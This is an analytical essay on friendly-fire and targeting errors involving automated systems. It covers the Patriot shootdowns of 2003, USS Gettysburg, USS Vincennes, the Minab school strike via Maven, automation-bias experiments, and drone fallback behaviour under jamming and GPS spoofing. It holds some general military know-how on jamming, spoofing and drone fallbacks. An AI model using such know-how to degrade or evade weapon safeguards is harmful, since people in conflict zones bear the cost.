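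The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. on March 23 in Kuwait, which was 11:48 p.m. on March 22 Greenwich time, so accounts give both dates. According to the British inquiry, the Tornado had just begun its descent when the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

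The battery's software used criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, including types Iraq was not known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit displays did not show every failure of that kind. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The battery could not have tried Mode 1 either, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would also have failed if the IFF had lost all power.

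The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought this might explain why the codes had not arrived. It also meant the crew had a poor picture of what else was flying nearby. One late shipment may therefore have caused a common-mode failure, weakening two safeguards that had seemed independent.

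The Patriot crew followed their rules, so it is hard to find a human error in the usual sense. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a figure of three minutes between classification and destruction, but that includes more than the decision to fire. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Planners had also written the return route without considering the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire, and the Tornado's crew were following the published procedure when they flew towards the battery.

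On April 2 another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C. The pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, died instantly, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had registered a ballistic missile that did not exist. When neighbouring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". IFF gives little protection against this error, because a real ballistic missile would not reply either.

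In the 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that the battery was in auto-fire mode, but its launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the false track appeared, headquarters ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready. Headquarters meant this as a preparation and did not understand that it would remove the only barrier to an automatic launch. The system fired. The organisation had also contributed to the accident by placing radars where they could interfere with each other and connecting them poorly.

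The Defense Science Board thought the underlying problem was that the system's design did not suit the war in Iraq. Largely automatic operation and operators who trust the software make sense during a heavy missile attack, when almost everything on the screen is hostile and there is no time to discuss it. In Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

*Machine Failing* traces the mismatch to the 1980s, when the Army hired the manufacturer, Raytheon, to modernise the Patriot's software. Development ran in fixed stages, and soldiers tried the product only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. The IFF weaknesses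 were also known before the war, and pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them.

On this view, only the ghost track resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, and the rest was a known defect that nobody had fixed. The argument is convincing for the IFF problem, and the Board was puzzled that it had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The argument is weaker for the Tornado accident as a whole, which also required a silent transponder, missing radios and a route that led past the battery. That coincidence is similar to the one at Three Mile Island.

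### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. The ship coordinated air defence for the group around the carrier Harry S. Truman, which had just launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on December 21 (December 22 locally), the cruiser's watch team mistook jets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles.

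Several sources of information had failed at about the same time. The ship's IFF had malfunctioned. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the cruiser's main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening and had worked badly for weeks, according to Air Force Times' report on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

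The watch had also just changed shift, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). A missing reply looks like evidence of an enemy to operators who believe the equipment works. The team also thought that every friendly aircraft had landed, so they saw unknown contacts, apparently without IFF, coming towards the ships soon after a missile attack. A jet returning to a carrier approaches from much the same direction as a missile aimed at the ship.

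The cruiser fired two missiles about a minute apart. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. They stayed in the jet because the missile's motor had burned out, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

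The strike group's lawyer was one of the first to notice the mistake, when he or she saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, because the second missile followed so quickly. But the delay left the third jet in danger, and the ship could have fired many more missiles in five minutes if the crew had kept misreading their screens.

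The investigators put most of the blame on Gettysburg's commanding officer, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available. They also found that crew members at several levels had relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The officers and sailors on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior seems to be wrong. The admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). High reliability theorists admired the habit of speaking up on carriers, but it evidently did not extend to the cruiser protecting this one.

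Some of the reasons were organisational. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two, and one officer complained that the crews never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route. Nobody had properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

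Equipment problems played a larger part in the shootdown than the Navy's press release acknowledged. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The problem arose partly from the way different systems worked together, and more crew training could not have fixed it. *Machine Failing* finds a similar gap in older inquiries. The 153-page official report on USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, never names the company that developed the ship's combat system.

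The launch in the second Patriot shootdown was automatic, but in the Gettysburg case a person decided to fire. That person still relied almost entirely on machines for information about what was in the sky, and much of that information was wrong or missing.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Friendly fire doesn't require much automation. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. Many people took this to mean that missiles fired from the ground had hit the jets.

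Within a day, suspicion had moved to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to people familiar with the case cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data list all three jets as lost to friendly fire. That settles the classification, but the claim that a Kuwaiti pilot shot them down still rests on unnamed sources.

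A former US fighter pilot called the episode "perplexing". A pilot who meets an unknown aircraft beyond visual range should query it by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly closer and look. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft at close range, and flying without a working transponder is not in itself a hostile act. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, so a machine fault remains possible. The defenders also had reason to be nervous. Iranian missiles and drones were attacking Kuwait, and a day earlier a drone had got through its defences and killed six American soldiers. Two air forces were sharing a small, crowded airspace during the attack. If the reports are right, a pilot made the decision to fire, and the drones contributed by making the defenders nervous and filling the sky.

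Something similar may have happened near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, when an American pilot ejected from an F-16. Two days later, CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment by Central Command attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. It is too early to say what caused the incident.

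### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

The same mistakes can kill civilians. On December 25, 2024, three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia with 67 people on board. Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones at the time, and missile fragments damaged the aircraft's controls. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

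Russia's aviation authority first suggested that the plane had hit birds. In February 2025 Kazakhstan's preliminary report described damage by metal objects from outside, without identifying the weapon. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner while the defenders were tracking three Ukrainian drones. Putin also mentioned technical failures in the air-defence system but did not explain them. This account comes from the government responsible for the missiles, so it is uncertain how much of the error was technical and how much was human. The crew had lost satellite navigation near Grozny, where jamming was a common defence against drones.

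The organisational failure is clearer. Air traffic controllers were still handling an airliner near Grozny while missile crews were firing at drones in the same area. An airliner is far bigger and faster than most drones and openly transmits its identity to civilian controllers, but these differences help only if the missile crew can see the information and has time to use it. Closing the airspace as soon as the drones appeared would have protected the passengers whatever was wrong with the missile system.

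### Two lasers near El Paso

Two incidents near El Paso, a Texan city on the Mexican border, did far less harm in February 2026. In the first, officers of Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, used a laser weapon on loan from the Army against what they took to be a drug cartel's drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian airspace, had not finished assessing the laser's danger to other aircraft. It closed the airspace over the city of nearly 700,000 people for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights.

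Accounts differ on what the laser hit, if anything. The White House insisted that it had brought down a cartel drone. According to Altman's *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (2026), several news organisations reported that the object was a Mylar party balloon. According to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the laser did not hit a target at all. The balloon account is technically plausible, since a system sensitive enough to find small drones will also find balloons. But without the sensor recordings, outsiders can't establish whether the equipment or its operators misidentified the object, or even whether they destroyed it.

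The government acknowledged more about the second incident, which became public on February 26. The Pentagon, the FAA and the border agency said in a joint statement that the military had used a laser against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure did not affect commercial flights.

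The operators in the second case misjudged the drone, and no public evidence points to a machine fault. The number of drones in the area made the judgement difficult. Officials counted more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day, and cartels use drones there to carry drugs and watch patrols. The main failure was probably organisational. The military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency, which had fired the first laser about two weeks earlier. Both were flying or shooting in the same area under different laws, and whoever fired at the drone apparently didn't know whose it was. A shared list of flights might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

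## Why human approval does not always catch a mistaken target

Armed forces often answer worries about automated targeting by promising that a person will approve each strike. Approval does little to prevent mistaken strikes unless that person can recognise a wrong target and stop the attack. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, because the main risks come from how people use machines and sometimes over-rely on them.

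Adding a person can even make an accident more likely. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the jet's angle more reliably than they could. The Navy can establish this because catapult launches are much alike. Targets and their surroundings vary far more, so it is harder to establish whether a person or a computer identifies targets more reliably.

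### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the machine, enough time to use it, an understanding of how the machine fails, and the authority to refuse.

A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used cannot provide an independent check. An officer who confirms a target by opening the software's source file learns only that the software copied the file correctly. Wood and colleagues point out that the way a display presents a choice can also affect judgement. Someone who sees the label "enemy command post" will probably look for signs of a command post.

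Reviewers run short of time when targets arrive faster than they can check them, or when a commander sets a deadline too tight for careful checking. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether reviewers understand the software. Human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, but experience may not teach them this if the machine is nearly always right. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had learned to trust their system and had little training in recognising its false alarms. Reviewers also need to know what the software does not check, or they may assume it has checked everything.

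A formal right to refuse a target may not be enough if refusing delays an operation and requires an explanation, while approving does neither. Some people do overrule a machine under pressure, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983, but institutions can make this harder. According to Sullivan, the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for a review of resources for exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI. This gives units a reason to keep using a tool they doubt.

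### USS Vincennes

People can also misread correct data from a machine. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking jet.

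About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. According to *Machine Failing*, the Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling. Operators had to compare altitudes over time in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer, had pushed for an indicator for this in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. He had served on ships with earlier versions of the system during the Vietnam War.

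The Navy and Congress blamed the crew's mistake on "scenario fulfillment", in which a trained crew that expects an attack unconsciously misreads the evidence to fit that expectation. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. For instance, the crew may have mistaken the aircraft's shrinking distance for a falling altitude.

They may even have been reading data for a different aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to one that another American ship had entered. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about track 4474 would have received the altitude of the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner's.

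Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. That would make the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *Machine Failing* supports only the narrower claim that the altitude data were right and the crew misreported them. If the crew ignored a clear answer from Aegis, more trust in the system would have helped, but if they had to calculate the answer under pressure, they needed a better display.

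Practice might also have helped, but the Navy's tests of Aegis were not very realistic. US government auditors found that crews in those tests could predict roughly when a threat would appear, where it would come from and what type it would be. Newsweek reported that the Vincennes' tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

### Experiments on automation bias

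Experimenters can change one condition at a time, such as the quality of a display, which is impossible with a past event like the Vincennes shootdown. Many have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly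 varied whether the advice was correct, whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. The differences are fairly small, however, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

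The participants also found the task very hard. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would average 2.5, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and civilians in 23%, according to the summary statistics. In the main comparison, the rates were 6.5% and 11.6%. By either measure, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians. Cadets also responded more to information about testing than civilians did. In the main comparison, they switched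 in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was still under way, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' caution, but say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who did well in practice usually switched answers less. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

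*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone strikes in which people were easier to sway. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants watched a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, without their knowing. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by an average of 16%, although the robot's random agreement was no evidence that they were right.

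The 58% is closer to Horowitz and Kahn's 23% than it looks, because the 23% is a share of all rounds, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If the adviser disagreed about half the time and participants rarely switched after agreement, they would have switched in about 45% of disagreements.

Working with an adviser for months may not make people more sceptical of the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians in a fictional war. When the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the rates for robot and human advisers were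 almost identical. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

That dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured whether advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error. Some cadets might also have changed their minds without advice, and the study had no group that answered again without it for comparison. Still, the similar results for robots and humans suggest that a second human reviewer may not help much if that person sees the first reviewer's recommendation before forming a view.

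These experiments are good evidence that advice can change people's judgements, but they do not measure how often a targeting officer would approve a wrong target. The participants weren't short of sleep, under fire or under pressure from a commander. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model how the military identifies targets. Real officers also have training, colleagues and legal duties, which may make them more careful than someone answering a survey.

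Other differences between the identification experiments and real use could make real reviewers less likely to catch an error. The advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, while a tool in service might be wrong once in several hundred cases. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in the experiments also gave their own answer before they received advice, while a reviewer who starts with the machine's recommendation may never form an independent opinion.

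People also misidentify targets without AI. According to Sullivan, military researchers traced about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, and confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects to see, was a recurring problem. The case for or against a targeting tool therefore depends on whether it makes such mistakes easier or harder to notice.

### How an outdated entry passes through the targeting chain

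Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main American tool for this work. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff find targets, prepare strikes and coordinate operations. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

An error in the data can go uncorrected through every later stage of such a process. Suppose an army's database lists an enemy building as a barracks, but the enemy has since turned it into a clinic. A vision model detects a building of the right size at the right coordinates in a recent image, with vehicles outside. The detection is correct, but it does not show who uses the building. Another program searches the database for sites that fit the commander's aims and nominates the building because it is labeled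 a barracks. Ranking software then moves it up the list because destroying a barracks would weaken the enemy quickly.

Planners choose a weapon that can destroy a concrete building of that size. They expect few civilian deaths, since few civilians live in barracks. A lawyer concludes that a barracks is a lawful target. The file then reaches the commander with approvals from several specialists. Each has answered a different question correctly, but all have assumed that the building is still a barracks.

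When every stage relies on the same out-of-date entry, people can become more confident at each stage although nobody has added evidence about who is inside the building. If one entry in 500 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets will contain about two such mistakes, even if the rest of the software works perfectly. More accurate detection would not help much, because the building exists and the error is about who is inside it.

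Wood and colleagues distinguish between tools that process intelligence and tools that nominate targets. Reviewers have to check the two differently. If a processing tool detects a lorry, the reviewer can compare the detection with the original image. A nomination may combine a dozen sources, so the reviewer has to find out which source supplied the decisive fact and when somebody last confirmed it.

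### How much time each target gets

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, which sounds far too fast for careful review. But reviewers can work in parallel. If R reviewers are on duty for T minutes, and each of N targets needs k separate checks, the average time for each check is:

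R × T ÷ (N × k)

If 20 reviewers worked around the clock to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they would have about 29 minutes for each target. If three people had to check every target separately, each would have less than 10 minutes. If the 20 reviewers worked in two 12-hour shifts, only ten would be on duty at once, and that time would halve to just under five minutes. The number of people who checked the Iranian targets is not public, so the 20 reviewers are only an illustration.

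Separate checks are worth the delay only if they examine different things. Three people who each spend ten minutes on the same file may find less than one person who spends half an hour, part of it studying a recent satellite image.

The number of strikes in a day is also an imperfect guide to how quickly staff review targets, because they can prepare a list in advance. The pace of strikes later fell. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month. That is roughly 430 a day, or about an hour of review for each if 20 people were on duty. Even so, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that military operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets.

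Software can take over clerical work, giving people more time to check targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. A commander can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. A much smaller staff is also less likely to include someone who knows that a building has changed hands.

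A reviewer who has half an hour to check a mistaken target may still approve it if commanders accept weak evidence. Early reports about Lavender, the Israeli tool, suggested that reviewers had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the way Lavender was used reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

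On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ slightly. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had new entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American targeting data still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which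 summarises a New York Times report.

At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The US government therefore had the correct information for years, but it didn't reach the people who reviewed the target. Staff fed the old classification into Maven with other potential targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

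Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described several missed chances to catch the error. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, because staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound.

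Another check had largely disappeared. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten people splitting the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each. Nobody from the team reviewed the school. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and commanders had left the team out of the planning. It remains uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but mapping nearby civilian life was part of the team's job.

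Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, saying it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. Maven may therefore have worked as specified while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible, but it might not have caught the error in Minab.

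The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. Sullivan notes that the US military reportedly used Claude at the start of its operations in Iran. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His statement suggests that a company supplying a model for military use may not learn enough about an accident to correct a fault.

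Outdated intelligence has the strongest support of the proposed causes, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed long before the strike. The evidence for over-reliance on AI comes mainly from unnamed officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes essentially the same account to Bloomberg, so it adds little independent confirmation. The database entry would have been wrong even if people had compiled the target list by hand. Maven may have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the process and giving staff false reassurance, but no public evidence establishes that the strike would not have happened without it.

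The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. Its investigation began in March and, according to the officials, had been almost complete for several months by September, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that the United States had not done so publicly.

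A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher judgement that month, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding and does not rule out an accident, since an unintended strike can still be someone's fault.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

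## What drones do when they lose contact with their operators

An operator can call off a drone in flight only while in contact with it, usually by radio. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that designers must decide in advance what a drone, often carrying a live warhead, will do when it loses contact.

### The two links and how they fail

Most drones depend on a control link and on satellite navigation. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Satellite navigation gives the autopilot the drone's position by timing signals from at least four satellites.

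A jammer broadcasts noise on the control link's frequencies. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so the defender gains an advantage as the drone approaches. If a drone is ten kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 100 times as strongly as the commands. Pilots therefore often lose control shortly before the drone reaches its target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers frequently interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and the drone's software may be unable to distinguish this from jamming.

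Satellite signals are even easier to jam because they come from about 20,000 kilometres away and arrive very faint. A receiver that loses them reports that it has no position, which can trigger a fallback. Spoofing, or sending false signals, can be more dangerous because the receiver reports a plausible but wrong position, so no fallback starts. If false signals shift a drone's apparent position five kilometres to the east, the autopilot will compensate by flying five kilometres too far west. An enemy can also try to imitate the pilot's commands, but encryption makes this much harder.

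### Every fallback has its own accident

Designers can choose among several responses to a lost link, and some drones combine them.

| Fallback | What it requires | Accident it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | A correct position | The drone brings a live warhead back to its own crew, or to the wrong place if somebody has spoofed its position |
| Land at once | Enough power and a clear spot | An unexploded charge ends up in a field or street, where civilians may find it |
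| Self-destruct | A reliable trigger | The charge explodes, or debris falls, wherever the drone happens to be |
| Continue on inertial or visual navigation | Sensors that work without outside signals | The drone drifts off course, or arrives after the situation at the target has changed |
| Search for a target | Image recognition | The software picks the wrong object and nobody can stop the attack |

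No fallback is safest everywhere. Self-destruction makes sense over an empty field but not over a town, and a drone that has lost its position may lack the information to determine which is below it. A long wait before the fallback starts avoids wasting drones on brief interruptions, but it also lets a drone fly further without contact.

One widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the VGI-9, has a feature its makers call cruise control. CSIS explains that when jamming begins, the pilot can fix the drone's altitude, speed and direction so that it flies through the jammed area and, with luck, regains contact on the other side. This saves many drones that would otherwise crash. But if contact doesn't return, the drone may keep flying until its battery runs out. Wind makes its destination harder to predict, because a crosswind of five metres per second will push a drone that holds only its heading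 three kilometres sideways in ten minutes.

Inertial navigation estimates a drone's position by adding up its measured accelerations and turns, but small measurement errors add up too, so the estimate drifts. Visual navigation can correct the drift by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. It doesn't use satellite signals, so spoofing them doesn't affect it. Ukrainian long-range drones use it to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, on routes that often have more than 1,000 waypoints. Fog, darkness or fresh snow can make the view hard to match, and a drone that gets lost on a long flight may come down in another country, as some have in NATO states.

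### Why jamming favours autonomy

An army can avoid radio jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control until impact. Russia was the first to do this on a large scale. The cable limits the drone's range, however, and can snag or break. Onboard software can guide the drone without a cable, and Hindustan Times points out that a drone without a radio link also does not reveal where its operator is.

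Frontline operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. The study estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module, which starts at $150, makes hits two to five times as likely.

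These figures come mainly from people who make or use the technology, and public tests are too small to check them. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit their targets. A module that hits three times in four would have about a 6% chance of hitting all ten. The September trial by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence required two hits in three, which a drone that hits half the time would have had an even chance of achieving. The ministry's figure of a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes counts only successes, so more launches alone could explain it.

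The technology has improved, though. In May 2025, a developer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) called machine vision "raw" and said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. Sixteen months later, six companies passed a test at that distance. According to the website Trench Art, AI guidance became common on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

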